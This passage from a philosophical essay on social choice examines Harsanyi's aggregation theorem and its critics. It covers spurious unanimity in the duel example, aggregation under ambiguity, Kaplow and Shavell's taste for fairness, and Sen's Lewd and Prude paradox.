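She can again treat the literature as a tie-breaker, using its chance of survival only to decide between lotteries with the same expected value of U1 + U2. Her ranking then satisfies every expected utility axiom except continuity, because she would give up the certainty that the literature survives for any increase in the probability of C, however small.

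Harsanyi's premises exclude some strictly welfarist views as firmly as they exclude holistic terms. Suppose a second evaluator ignores literature but gives priority to the badly off, counting a person's utility of 0, 1 or 2 as 0, 1.5 or 2. Adding up her scores for the two people gives 0, 3 and 4 for A, B and C, the same values of V as before, so she opposes the same unanimous preferences. The premises also exclude an egalitarian who subtracts half the gap between two people from their total. She gives (5, 5) a score of 10 but gives a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) a score of only 5, though each person has an expected utility of 5 either way. An objection to these premises could therefore defend a concern for equality without supporting any separate weight for the literature.

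### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a single dose of medicine would give whichever of two people receives it a utility of 1 and leave the other with 0. An impartial evaluator thinks it equally good for either of them to have it. The mixture axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the medicine to person 1. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives person 2 a fair chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list this among the objections to the expected utility axioms, especially the mixture axiom.

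An evaluator who agrees with Diamond could rank lotteries by the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. Giving person 1 the medicine scores 1, and tossing the coin scores about 1.41. This rule satisfies all the Pareto conditions for lotteries, but V is no longer a weighted sum of utilities, so the theorem's utilitarian conclusion fails. But once the coin has landed in favour of person 1, another toss again scores higher than handing over the medicine, so the evaluator will keep tossing indefinitely unless she takes the first toss into account.

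The single-society proof used only Pareto indifference and a transitive ranking, and it works equally well with lotteries in place of states. An evaluator who accepts Pareto indifference for lotteries must therefore rank them by people's expected utilities alone, whether or not she accepts the mixture axiom. B and the even lottery on A and C both give each person an expected utility of 1, so she must rank them as equally good.

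One can also defend the mixture axiom by including the coin toss in the description of the state. Person 1 getting the medicine after a fair toss is then a different state from person 1 simply being given it. If person 2 is better off for having had a fair chance, her utility is higher in the state with the toss, and the weighted sum includes that gain. If neither person is better off for it, Pareto indifference gives the fairness of the toss no weight, just as it gives the literature none.

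### Unanimity before and after the result

Other critics keep the Pareto principle for certain states and reject it for lotteries. Greaves (2016) points out in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a reason to do this. Both people prefer the earlier coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to (4.9, 4.9) for certain, because the toss gives each of them an expected well-being of 5 rather than 4.9. But whichever way the coin lands, one of them will end up with 0, and an egalitarian already knows that she will then wish she had chosen (4.9, 4.9). Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would with full information. On that view, the unanimous preference for the toss carries little weight, because it exists only while nobody knows who will lose.

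This is a serious reason to doubt Harsanyi's premise, but it doesn't apply to the conflict over the 40/60 lottery. If the lottery resulted in A, the two people and the evaluator would all wish they had B. If it resulted in C, all three would be glad. Full information would therefore not divide the two people, nor would it turn the evaluator against the lottery in both cases. She disagrees with them only about how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

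She may still say that they left the literature out when they weighed the two. But that was already her reason for ranking x above y, and if she rejects unanimity over lotteries on this ground, she must also reject it for states that are certain.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to situations where people have to form their own.

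### A sum of what?

Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem concerns a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are defined by each person's ranking of lotteries. Sen argued in the 1970s that nothing in the theorem connects these utilities to well-being, and Weymark later developed the objection in detail.

Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. She is then cautious about risk, and finds 2.5 units of well-being for certain as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. If V is U1 + U2, V is the sum of the square roots of the two people's well-being. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people might have 5 units of well-being each, or one might have 10 and the other nothing. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but V is about 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second. An evaluator who accepts all of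 Harsanyi's premises can therefore be a prioritarian about well-being. The theorem excludes the priority view that gives extra weight to people with low von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

Harsanyi replied that it would be a "camouflage operation" to add up these utilities when choosing policies and then refuse to call them welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point. Sen believed he could judge differences in well-being by introspection, without looking at anyone's attitude to risk, so his objection was not about what to call the utilities.

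Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen, but add that the theorem still connects two seemingly separate subjects, risk and inequality. If it is reasonable for one person to be cautious in gambling with her own well-being, the social ranking must be correspondingly averse to inequality between people. If an even chance of doubling or losing all her well-being is exactly as good for her as keeping what she has, the ranking is utilitarian. Harsanyi's argument would be complete if prospects should always be ranked for a person by her expected well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis and admits that it looks implausible at first.

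Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not pick out one scale of measurement, so there was no definite sum of well-being for Harsanyi to have missed. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can say which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" might mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is one way to make amounts of well-being precise, and if we adopt it, utilitarianism follows.

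How far this succeeds depends on whether another scale has a better claim to the word. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several candidates. Health economists ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. A more general method is to have people rank exchanges. If swapping a bad outcome for a middling one is as good as swapping the middling one for a good one, the middling outcome is halfway between the other two. Anyone who can make such judgements without thinking about gambles has a scale of the kind Sen wanted, and it need not match the one that lotteries produce. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he does not think their proposal settles the question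 in Harsanyi's favour.

Fleurbaey and Mongin take up Sen's complaint that Harsanyi never defined well-being independently. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's well-being and ranks riskless states by total well-being. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Her extended ranking must then follow a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This weighted sum must therefore always put riskless states in the same order as total well-being does.

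If one unit of well-being moves from person 2 to person 1, the total stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too. Person 1's gain in weighted utility therefore always equals person 2's loss, however well off either was to begin with. So for each person, every extra unit of well-being must add the same amount of utility, and utility and well-being differ only in their zero and unit. Any evaluator who accepts Harsanyi's premises, utilitarian or not, must therefore rank states by a weighted sum of well-being. The full proof also needs continuity and enough variety in how well-being can be distributed. It doesn't make the weights equal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. Greaves, too, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Equal weights require a separate principle of impartiality between people.

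The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend her ranking. Two of the cautious people described earlier, whose utility is the square root of their well-being, are both indifferent between 2.5 units each for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total well-being is 5 under the certain option and 10 under the toss, whichever way the coin lands. A utilitarian who follows expected utility theory must therefore prefer the toss, however she extends her ranking, and this violates Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that a follower of Harsanyi can hardly reject his conditions on the utilitarian's behalf. This is a fair reply to a critic who accepts the conditions and objects only that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. But someone who believes that people may reasonably be cautious with their own well-being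 will conclude that classical utilitarianism conflicts with Harsanyi's premises.

Mongin (1994) used social welfare functionals to prove an analogue of the theorem for many profiles. He argued that this result answers at least one of Sen's major objections, but left several questions of interpretation open.

Sen's objection to Harsanyi belongs to an argument between welfarists about well-being, and it doesn't help a defender of the literature, whoever is right. V is a weighted sum of utilities plus a constant, and L is absent from that formula whether the utilities are well-being, its square root or something with no welfare interpretation.

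### How much a small violation allows

An evaluator might respect unanimity except when the common gain is small. Nascimento's theorem bounds exactly how far she can then depart from a weighted sum. It uses a version of the Pareto principle with a tolerance ε. If nobody has lower expected utility in p than in q, V for p may fall below V for q by at most ε. He proves that V satisfies this condition if and only if there are nonnegative weights and a constant such that V is always within ε/2 of the weighted sum plus the constant. If we relax only Pareto indifference in the same way, the same result holds except that some weights may be negative. Strictly positive weights require a more complicated condition.

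In the example with A, B and C, the largest violation is between B and the even lottery. Both people are indifferent between them, but V is 3 for B and 2 for the lottery, so ε must be at least 1. The theorem then guarantees a weighted sum within half a unit of V. That sum is U1 + U2 + 0.5, which gives 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 for A, B and C, where V gives 0, 3 and 4.

Nascimento presents this as evidence that Harsanyi's conclusion is stable, since small departures from the Pareto principle produce rankings that are close to utilitarian. But the result also leaves room for someone who values the literature, because he shows that the condition is also equivalent to writing V as a weighted sum of utilities plus an extra term that varies by at most ε. That extra term can be the value of the literature. If she is willing to override unanimous interests when no more than one unit of V is at stake, she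 can give all holistic goods together a weight of at most one unit. The theorem therefore shows how much tolerance holistic terms require, which rises in proportion to their weight, but it doesn't add to the case against them. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the range of V. Here V runs from 0 to 4, so with an ε of 4 the condition would allow any ranking.

### Where the weights come from

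Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and multiplying one person's utilities by ten while dividing her weight by ten leaves the social ranking unchanged. Peitler and Schlag start with five conditions and look for a rule that sets the weights for every profile and every menu of feasible options.

- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected utility axioms.
- It satisfies strong Pareto together with Pareto indifference.
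- It doesn't depend on which person has which preferences.
- It doesn't depend on preferences about options outside the menu.
- Removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the others.

No rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag think the last two are too strict because context matters, and they weaken each in turn. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery may differ between people. If we require only that removing comparable options makes no difference, and keep the other four conditions, exactly one rule remains. It sets each person's utility to 0 for her worst option on the menu and 1 for her best, then adds up the utilities. If we instead let preferences about options outside the menu matter unless those options are comparable, the only remaining rule also adds up utilities,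 but sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best of all possible options, feasible or not. Both results assume a finite number of possible options, at least 2n + 4 for n people.

The first of these rules can reverse its ranking when the menu grows. Suppose person 1 has utility 1 from option p and 0 from q, while person 2 has 0 from p and 1 from q. If these are the only options, both score 1. If the menu gains a third option that gives person 1 a utility of 4 and person 2 a utility of 0, person 1's utility from p is only a quarter of her new range, so p scores 0.25 and q still scores 1.

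Peitler and Schlag illustrate the second rule with a pricing example. A monopolist with no production costs either charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30. The single price raises the adults' total benefit from $61,250 to $80,000 and lowers the students' from $10,000 to $2,500, so it ranks higher on the usual measure, which adds up the dollar amounts. As a fraction of what each group would gain if the product were free, the adults' benefit rises from 0.25 to about 0.33 and the students' falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. If the groups are equally large, the rule therefore favours separate prices.

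Context of this kind consists only of the menu of options and people's preferences over them. Both rules satisfy Pareto indifference and ignore the options' labels, so swapping the names of two options, along with everyone's preferences about them, only swaps their places in the ranking. For these rules, whether a literature survives in an option is part of its label. Adding an option in which it survives can change how much person 1's interests count against person 2's, but adding any other option that both people liked just as much would have the same effect.

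## Unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, but few real decisions are like that. The outcome of a prospect, such as a new policy or a war, depends on events whose likelihood people must judge for themselves. They may all prefer the same prospect even though at least one of them has the facts wrong.

### The duel

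*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the standard example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. If they fight, one wins and the other dies.

| Outcome | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

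A man who gives himself a chance p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, so he wants to fight if p is above 5/6. Suppose each man puts his own chance at 90%. Each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from fighting and 0 from staying at home. Both prefer the duel, so it is socially better if we apply the Pareto principle to prospects.

But their chances of winning can't add up to 180%. If the first man's real chance is q, the second man's is 1 − q, and no value of q makes the duel worthwhile for both. The total is −4 whoever wins, so a utilitarian doesn't need to know who is the better shot.

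Unanimity over outcomes doesn't have this weakness. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) note in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. Two people who trade rice for wine because they like different things each get what they wanted, but if they trade because they expect incompatible things to happen, at least one of them may well be mistaken.

### Spurious unanimity

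In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) uses "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people share a preference but not their reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some expect foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge only to add a little convenience.

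Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that preferences alone are not such a reason. If she relies only on the individuals, she has to use their reasons, which conflict here. Their agreement therefore gives her no grounds for favouring or opposing the bridge. Similarly, Gilboa and his coauthors do not claim that the duel should not take place.

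One might reply that the two gentlemen are entitled to decide for themselves. Mongin treats this as a political principle about who should decide, separate from the Pareto principle, which concerns what is better. The men could have a right to fight a duel even if it makes things worse.

### Why the impossibility arises

Someone who maximises subjective expected utility assigns utilities to outcomes and her own probabilities to events, and ranks prospects by their expected utility. Mongin proved in 1995 that if all individuals and society rank prospects this way, and the individuals differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, the Pareto principle leaves almost no room for a social ranking. Under some technical conditions, weak Pareto leads to a form of dictatorship, where society takes either its probabilities or its utilities from one person. Strong Pareto combined with Pareto indifference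 leads to a contradiction. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, gives a version for two people who rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. In this version, if their utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical.

To see why, suppose that society adds up the two gentlemen's expected utilities. We can sort the terms of that sum by event:

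| Event | First man's term | Second man's term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 0.9 × 1 | 0.1 × (−5) | 0.4 |
| Second man wins | 0.1 × (−5) | 0.9 × 1 | 0.4 |

The duel scores 0.8 in total because, whoever wins, the winner's utility counts nine times as much as the dead man's. No single social utility function can weight the men this way, since the relative weight of their utilities would have to change with the result. That relative weight is the same in both events only if the men assign the same probabilities to the events, or if one man's utility has a weight of zero. If they had the same utility function, the relative weight would not matter.

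Society could let its utilities depend on events, and Mongin showed in 1998 that this makes consistent aggregation possible. In the duel, however, society would then side with whoever survives. Mongin and Pivato also object that we could no longer identify a unique set of probabilities as society's beliefs.

Giving up expected utility doesn't help much. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) considers a wide class of preferences that includes most recent models of choice under uncertainty. It assumes that for each person there are two outcomes between which only she has a preference. Strong Pareto can then hold only if everyone, including society, maximises subjective expected utility with the same probabilities. Preferences in this class must still satisfy the requirement that a prospect is better if its outcome is better whatever happens. That requirement alone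 is enough for a utilitarian to prefer peace to the duel, since peace has the higher total welfare whoever would have won.

### Applying unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues respond by narrowing the Pareto principle. They call a prospect a lottery if everyone agrees on the probabilities of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition is that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. The condition does not apply to the duel, because the duelists disagree about the probabilities of its outcomes.

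They prove that, when everyone maximises subjective expected utility, the condition holds if and only if society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The first half is Harsanyi's theorem. The second half is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover cases in which beliefs differ. The proof starts with events that everyone considers exactly 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between getting the better of two outcomes if such an event occurs and getting it if the event doesn't occur. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of 50%. Since we can divide events in the model as finely as we like, this is enough to make society's probability for every event a weighted sum of individual ones.

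The weights on beliefs add up to 1, though further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights. The belief weights don't have to match the weights on utilities, so society can count a reckless optimist's welfare in full and largely ignore his forecasts. If society weights the two duellists' beliefs equally, and their utilities equally, it gives each man a 50% chance of winning. The duel then has a total expected utility of −4, and society ranks it below no duel.

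Society can still approve of some plans about which people have different beliefs. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit if a joint project succeeds and lose 1 unit if it fails. One puts the chance of success at 60% and the other at 80%. The project is not a lottery, but a society that averages their beliefs would also favour it, because any average of the two probabilities is above 50%. In their 2013 paper, Gilboa and colleagues propose that a unanimous preference counts if there is a single belief that would justify it for everyone if they all held it. A belief that the project has a 70% chance of success would justify it for both people, but no shared belief would justify the duel for both duellists.

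Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading when people have private information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people think that exactly one of three events has occurred, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One then learns that it was not the third event, and the other that it was not the first. Each now gives the second event a probability of about 4%. They must choose between an option that pays each of them 100 units unless the second event has occurred, and one that pays the same amount only if it has. Both prefer the first option, because its expected payoff is about 96 units, compared with about 4 for the other. They also agree about its chance of paying, so a restricted Pareto principle for strict preferences requires society to choose it. But their combined information rules out the first and third events, so the second must have occurred and the first option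 pays nothing.

According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted condition can already pool their private information. If she overrides their unanimous preference in this case, she gives them what they would both choose after briefly sharing that information with each other.

### When people are unsure of the probabilities

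The impossibility may depend on everyone having exact probabilities. Economists call it ambiguity when a person finds a range of probabilities plausible. In Truman Bewley's model, she considers one prospect at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in her range, and otherwise she reserves judgement.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues proved in 2016 that, if society reserves judgement in the same way, it can satisfy the Pareto principle and give weight to everyone's tastes as long as everyone's ranges of probabilities overlap. To see why they must overlap, suppose two prospects affect only Ann. Everyone else is indifferent between them, so society must share any preference Ann is sure of. If her tastes have positive weight, society therefore can't use a probability that she rules out. The same is true of Bob, so society's probabilities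 must lie in both ranges. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of them must get zero weight.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough when plausibility comes in degrees. In his model, each probability carries a penalty, zero for the most plausible and higher for the rest. A less plausible probability prevents a comparison only if the loss of expected utility under it exceeds the penalty. If people's tastes are diverse enough, society can give everyone positive weight only if some probability is among the most plausible for all of them. If Ann finds 50% most plausible and Bob finds 51% most plausible, society must ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's figure nearly as plausible. This holds even though Nakamura allows society's ranking to be incomplete and even intransitive.

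People can also unanimously decline to make a judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider the principle that if nobody judges one prospect to be at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 units and takes 70 from Bob if an event occurs, and does the reverse if it doesn't. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both think the event has a probability between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann expects 24 − 14 = 10 from the reform, so she won't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Bob won't either, because he expects 10 if the probability is 20%. Under the principle, society therefore can't make that judgement, even though the reform lowers total utility by 40 whether or not the event occurs.

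Ann and Bob have identical beliefs, but their unanimity is still spurious because each relies on a different part of the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse, society can satisfy this principle and give weight to more than one person only if those people share a single exact probability.

They then limit the principle to cases without any conflict of tastes, and the impossibility disappears. Society's utilities are again a weighted sum of individual utilities. Whichever plausible probability we pick from each person, society must also find some average of them plausible. Suppose Ann's range is 60% to 80%, Bob's is 20% to 30%, and the reform now gives both of them 30 if the event occurs and −70 otherwise. The reform breaks even at 70%, so neither of them is sure that it is at least as good as the status quo. A society that adopted Ann's 80% as its only probability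 would be sure. The limited principle rules this out, because if we pick 60% from Ann and 30% from Bob, society must find some probability between the two plausible.

The difficulty comes from conflicting beliefs, not from reserving judgement itself. In Kurata and Nakamura (2026), *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, people are unsure of their own tastes but agree on the probabilities. Society can then satisfy the unlimited principle by using weighted sums of utilities.

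### What an override reveals

A strict welfarist may therefore have good reason to oppose something that everyone wants, such as the duel. If an evaluator overrides a unanimous preference between prospects, we can't conclude that she gives weight to a holistic good.

For example, suppose the literature survives in an archive and both people have 10 units. They could close the archive, which would destroy the literature, and bet the proceeds against each other. The winner would end up with 14 and the loser with 4. Each thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 12 and prefers the bet. They could also share the proceeds instead of betting them, which would give each of them 10.5 for certain.

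| Option | Utilities | Total utility | F (total plus 2 if the literature survives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the archive | (10, 10) | 20 | 22 |
| Close it and bet | (14, 4) or (4, 14) | 18 | 18 |
| Close it and share | (10.5, 10.5) | 21 | 21 |

A utilitarian and the evaluator with F both refuse the bet, so we can only tell them apart by how they respond to the certain option. The utilitarian closes the archive, while the evaluator with F keeps it.

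Even if spurious unanimity makes the Pareto principle fail for duels, this does not help the evaluator with F defend an exception for literatures. In the Kaplow–Shavell conflict, where she opposes a gain of half a unit each, both outcomes are certain, so nobody is relying on a doubtful forecast. Gilboa and colleagues count a certain outcome as a lottery, since everyone gives it a probability of 1. Their restricted condition therefore makes two certain states equally good if both give utilities (10, 10), whether or not the literature survives. Her earlier disagreement over lotteries with known probabilities also remains, because everyone accepted those probabilities.

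Mongin holds that spurious unanimity can also occur under certainty. Two people might both want the archive closed, one because she despises the old language and the other because she thinks its texts too sacred for public display. On his view, their agreement would carry no weight. But the evaluator with F disagrees with two people whose reasons don't conflict, since both simply want more rice and don't care about the literature. Mongin's argument also assumes a "non-creative" observer, who takes all her reasons from the individuals. Such an observer has no reason to save the literature, because neither individual has one.

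## Preference or well-being: what the theorems say under each reading of utility

The proofs have the same steps whether utility measures what a person wants or how well her life goes, but the objection to violating weak Pareto changes. An evaluator who violates it overrides what everybody wants on the first reading and prefers a state in which everybody is worse off on the second, and she can do either without doing the other.

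The running example didn't show this, because neither person cared about the literature. Suppose now that both do. They still can't read the language, and their lives go no better if its literature survives, but each would give up to 0.8 units of her own well-being to save it. Let W1 and W2 be their well-being. Each person's preferences then rank states by her own W plus 0.8L, and the evaluator ranks them by F = W1 + W2 + 2L.

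| State | Well-being | Literature | Preference score, each | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 10) | survives | 10.8 | 22 |
| y+ | (10.5, 10.5) | lost | 10.5 | 21 |

Both people prefer x to y+, but both are better off in y+. Weak Pareto ranks x above y+ when applied to preferences and y+ above x when applied to well-being, so no evaluator can satisfy both conditions here. The evaluator with F prefers x, as the two people do. A utilitarian who adds up well-being prefers y+, where the total is 21 rather than 20.

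F still conflicts with unanimous preference in other cases. Suppose that in a state without the literature both people have 10.9. Both prefer this state to x, by 10.9 to 10.8, but F ranks it lower, at 21.8 against 22. Changing the coefficient from 2 to 1.6 removes the conflict, because F then equals the sum of the two preference scores. With a coefficient of 1, the evaluator would make the opposite mistake and give up the literature for a gain of 0.6 each, which both people would refuse. So an evaluation with a holistic term can agree with people's preferences, but only if the coefficient matches the weight they give the literature. An evaluator who values the literature at two units regardless of what people want will match their preferences only by luck. On the well-being reading, every positive coefficient still leads to a conflict.

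### Four things a utility could measure

"What she wants" is itself ambiguous, which makes four readings in all.

| Utility measures | State that both people rank higher | What a violation of weak Pareto amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants, all things considered | x | Overriding what everyone wants |
| What she wants for her own life | y+ | Overriding what everyone wants for herself |
| What she would want if well informed | depends on what she would learn | Overriding what everyone would want if well informed |
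| How well her life goes | y+ | Preferring a state in which everyone is worse off |

Lawyers and economists often switch between these readings without saying so. Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, calls one state Pareto superior to another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and then infers that somebody's welfare or utility has improved. Farber (2003), in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?*, describes a Pareto improvement as a change that nobody would vote against, and adds that it makes someone better off and hurts no one. Both inferences hold when people want rice for themselves and know what they are getting. They fail for x and y+, where a unanimous vote would leave both voters worse off.

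The broadest reading of utility is all-things-considered preference, which includes a person's moral convictions and her hopes for strangers. This reading also makes the theorems easy to avoid. If the evaluator is person 1 and her preferences follow F, weak Pareto can never conflict with her ranking, because no preference is unanimous without hers. Her ranking also counts as welfarist, since person 1's utility alone determines it. On this reading, the theorems have force only against someone who judges for other people without sharing their wishes.

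A person's self-regarding preferences are the ones she would have if she thought only about her own life. With these preferences, both people would choose y+, and F goes against their self-interest. But they might both ask the evaluator to go against it. It can also be hard to say which preferences are self-regarding. A poet may want her language to survive so that people will read her poems after her death, and it isn't clear whether that preference is self-regarding.

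Harsanyi favoured an idealized reading, which counts the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Suppose both people want to save the archive because they believe it holds epic poems, when in fact it holds customs receipts. If they knew this, they would take the rice. But if the archive did hold literature, learning what was in it might make them care more about it, so idealization doesn't consistently favour either state.

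On the well-being reading, the conclusion is harsher. Kaplow and Shavell ask to whom we are being fair if everyone ends up worse off, and in the example of saving a literature, the answer is nobody. They add that individuals would unanimously reject a notion of fairness that made them all worse off. That is true only if nobody wants anything at the expense of her own well-being, but the two people in the example do. Fallon (2003), in *Should We All Be Welfare Economists?*, argues that on every plausible account of well-being, what is best for a person can differ from what she might rationally judge most worth choosing, typically because of a moral or aesthetic ideal. Wanting to save a literature one will never read is an example.

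### The taste for fairness

Kaplow and Shavell would answer that the example leaves something out of well-being. They count everything a person values, including aesthetic fulfilment and feelings for others. If someone feels better for knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, this adds to her well-being just as a glass of wine would. They call this a taste for fairness and weight it by how much people actually care. Counted this way, the survival of the literature adds 0.8 to each person's utility, so x gives (10.8, 10.8). A utilitarian then prefers x to y+, because total utility is 21.6 in x and 21 in y+, and saves the literature without any holistic term.

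Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky had applied the method to criminal punishment in 2000, by including in each person's utility her satisfaction or distress at the punishment of others. In *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions* (2003), Kornhauser calls the method a "strategy of incorporation". Taggart compares it to a vacuum cleaner, because it can take in any feature of a state that somebody has an attitude to.

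On this reply, culture and fair trials have value only through people's feelings about them, as Kaplow and Shavell themselves say. They think tastes for fairness are relevant to welfare but don't justify treating fairness as an independent principle. In the original example, neither person cares, so there are no such feelings to include in welfare.

Critics took a particular interest in this part of their theory, and Farber cites a critique by Ward Farnsworth called *The Taste for Fairness*. One difficulty is double counting. An evaluator who already values the literature at two units can't simply add people's concern for it to her formula, because that would make the literature worth 3.6 units even though the two people may care about it for the same reason she does. If she drops her own term instead, the literature's value depends on how many people admire it. With a million people who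 each care as much as these two, it would be worth 800,000 units. None of those people need think that the poems are better because so many others admire them.

A deeper difficulty is whether the two people want the literature to survive or want the contentment of believing it will. Suppose someone offers each of them the extra half sack of rice and a forged report that the literature is safe. They would feel as content as they do in x and have more to eat. They should welcome the offer if they want the contentment, but would refuse it if they want the literature itself to survive.

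Kaplow and Shavell partly allow for this. They suggest that someone who really cares about fairness must have some underlying motive, such as the guilt she would feel at supporting an unfair institution. Without one, they write, her view would be "an opinion on policy or ethics", not part of her well-being. Taggart quotes their example of a person who thinks doctors' liability for malpractice is unfairly heavy. That person may be no worse off because of the rule, and may only believe it is unwise because it raises medical costs.

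The distinction is sensible, but it creates a problem for the reply. If both people's concern for the literature is an opinion, it doesn't enter their utilities. A welfarist then prefers y+ and overrides a judgement that both people share. If opinions do enter, utility becomes all-things-considered preference. Then x doesn't leave anyone with lower utility than y+, but only because "utility" no longer means how well someone's life goes. Kaplow and Shavell need the broad meaning to incorporate the concern and the narrow one to say that ignoring it can leave people better off.

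Kornhauser made a related complaint, that they treat judgements like raw tastes although judgements can be mistaken. They reply that an analyst shouldn't take a mistaken preference at face value. If a crowd wants to lynch a suspect just after a terrible crime, for example, its members may deeply regret it later. But they also think that moral error differs from eating poison by mistake. Poison hurts a person even if she never finds out what it was, whereas someone who feels good about doing what she wrongly believes is right may go on feeling good. This distinction makes sense if the feeling is what matters, but it doesn't answer someone who cares whether she was actually right.

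Taggart argues that a welfarist cannot satisfy a genuine taste for fairness. Kaplow and Shavell define fairness as giving weight to something other than well-being. A taste for fairness in this sense is a wish that evaluators give such weight, and an evaluator who did so would no longer be a welfarist. A welfarist can only gratify related feelings, such as the satisfaction of seeing a criminal punished. Some people may have the preference Taggart describes. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, cite psychological studies which suggest that people sometimes prefer legal decisions not to be made on an economic basis.

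Taggart's argument is stronger against Kaplow and Shavell's advice to legal analysts than against welfarism as a ranking of states. A complete description of a state includes how its courts decide cases, so if people care enough about having courts that ignore welfare, a welfarist can rank the states with such courts highest. She could then recommend that officials stop reasoning as she does. But Kaplow and Shavell want analysts to reason about policy in terms of welfare alone, and an analyst who does so can't be the evaluator these people want.

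Kaplow and Shavell's final defence is that policy should depend only on well-being, whichever account of well-being is correct. Their proof does work for each account, but an advocate who adopts an account that leaves out people's convictions can't also claim to respect whatever everyone wants.

### Lewd and Prude

The absorption reply assumes that it is good to count everything people care about. Sen's liberal paradox is the best-known reason to doubt this. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from the idea that some choices are a person's own business. If she wants to sleep on her back, society should let her, even if most of her neighbours want her to sleep on her belly. Sen requires only that at least two people each get their way over at least one such choice between two states. He proves that no method of social choice can satisfy both this requirement and weak Pareto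 for every combination of preferences.

His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's reading it even more. In the version that Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption". Sen needs only these rankings, but numbers help show where they come from. Suppose Prude loses 2 units if he reads the book and 4 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 unit if he reads it and 3 if Prude does.

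| Who reads the book | Own life only (Prude, Lewd) | All things considered (Prude, Lewd) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Prude | (−2, 0) | (−2, 3) |
| Lewd | (0, 1) | (−4, 1) |

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only whether Prude reads, and he prefers that nobody does. Similarly, only Lewd's reading is at stake in the choice between Lewd and nobody, and he prefers to read. Under the liberty condition, Lewd reading therefore ranks above nobody reading, which ranks above Prude reading. But both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so weak Pareto ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading and completes the cycle Econlib describes.

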